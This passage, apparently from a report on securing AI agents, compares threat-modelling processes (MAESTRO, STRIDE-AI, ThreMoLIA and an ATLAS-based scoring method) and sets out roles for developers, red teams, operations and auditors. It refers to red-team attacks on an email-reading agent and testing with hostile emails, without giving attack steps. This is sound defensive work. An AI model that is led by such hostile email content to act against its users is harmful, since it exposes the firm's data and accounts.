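They also applied the method to five open-source AI projects. When they raised the scores of up to eight controls in each project to the maximum, the number of techniques rated 0 rose from two or fewer to nine in every project. But every project still had techniques rated 3, because they had not strengthened some core controls. In two projects they then made real changes, adding an automatic list of software components and a code scanner. One technique out of 54 improved in each project, which is a modest but believable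 result.

The ratings also depend on who does the scoring. Two assessors scored 15 controls in two of the projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores. Huang and colleagues find it reassuring that all but one of the 12 disagreements were by a single point, but a one-point difference matters much more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A 0 can push a technique to the highest rating if the control is essential to a core mitigation, and in seven of the disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. When a disagreement can't be resolved, Huang and colleagues keep the lower score, which is cautious and easy to audit.

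For the consulting firm, the method also has the drawback of leaving out any technique for which ATLAS lists no mitigation, because there is nothing to calculate. Going by the July 2026 links, three of the 12 techniques in the attack on the agent would be missing from the results. The firm's own matrix would show a technique with no mitigation as an empty row.

The tests also used only evidence from public code, which covered 15 of the method's 62 controls. A firm assessing its own agent could supply logs, contracts and records of exercises, so its ratings should be fairer than those of the five projects.

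### How the evidence compares

| Process | What it adds for this agent | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | A check that no part of the system is forgotten, including monitoring | Applications to several different systems |
| STRIDE-AI | A fixed order of work and a simple score | 150 interactions with one sandbox chatbot, before and after two defences |
| ThreMoLIA | Threat models that keep up with changes | One early trial with ChatGPT, with fuller tests planned |
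| Huang and colleagues' rules | Ratings that others can trace and repeat | Five open-source projects, two assessors on two of them, and a proof that the rules are consistent |

None of these tests shows that a team using the process suffers fewer thefts, and only the chatbot test involved attacks on a running system. A firm today could reasonably use ordinary STRIDE and ATLAS to find threats, tie every score to a piece of evidence as the rule-based method does, and run its own version of the chatbot test.

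### Who does what

The two kinds of list suit different people, and most of the work is in passing results between them.

| Who | Main work | List they use most | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Draw the data flows, set permissions, fix failures | OWASP's Top 10 lists and AISVS | The diagram and the actual settings |
| Red team | Choose attacks and test the controls | ATLAS | A result for each control and technique |
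| Security operations | Watch for attacks and respond | ATLAS and ATT&CK | Which alerts came, and how quickly someone acted |
| Auditors | Check that controls exist and keep working | SP 800-53 or the AI Controls Matrix | Findings, with evidence |
| The agent's business owner | Rate impact, accept or refuse the remaining risk, set the review date | Neither | A signed decision |

The red team reads the matrix by row and the auditors read it by column. If the red team's report uses ATLAS numbers and the auditors' report uses control numbers, somebody has to maintain the matrix that connects them, with the version of each list written at the top. The security operations team is a sensible choice, since it has to know both what attackers do and which alerts the firm has.

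In a small firm, one person may have three of these jobs. That is workable, but whoever set the permissions shouldn't be the only person who tests them, because he will test what he remembers setting. It would be better if a colleague from another department also tested the agent with a list of 20 hostile emails.

Researchers largely agree that teams should combine the lists. STRIDE-AI draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ATLAS and OWASP; ThreMoLIA draws on STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP; and the rule-based method joins ATLAS to its own set of controls. It is much less certain how often working teams do this. Jedrzejewski and colleagues report that existing threat-modelling tools need manual effort and security skills, and that nobody had validated methods for language-model applications in industrial settings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite a 2025 report by HiddenLayer in which 61% of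 organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy for it. HiddenLayer sells AI security, so the figure may be high, but even half of it would mean that many firms have agents reading their email and no threat model. Those firms would probably gain more from an afternoon spent drawing the data flows and checking which addresses the agent can write to than from a careful choice between the four processes.
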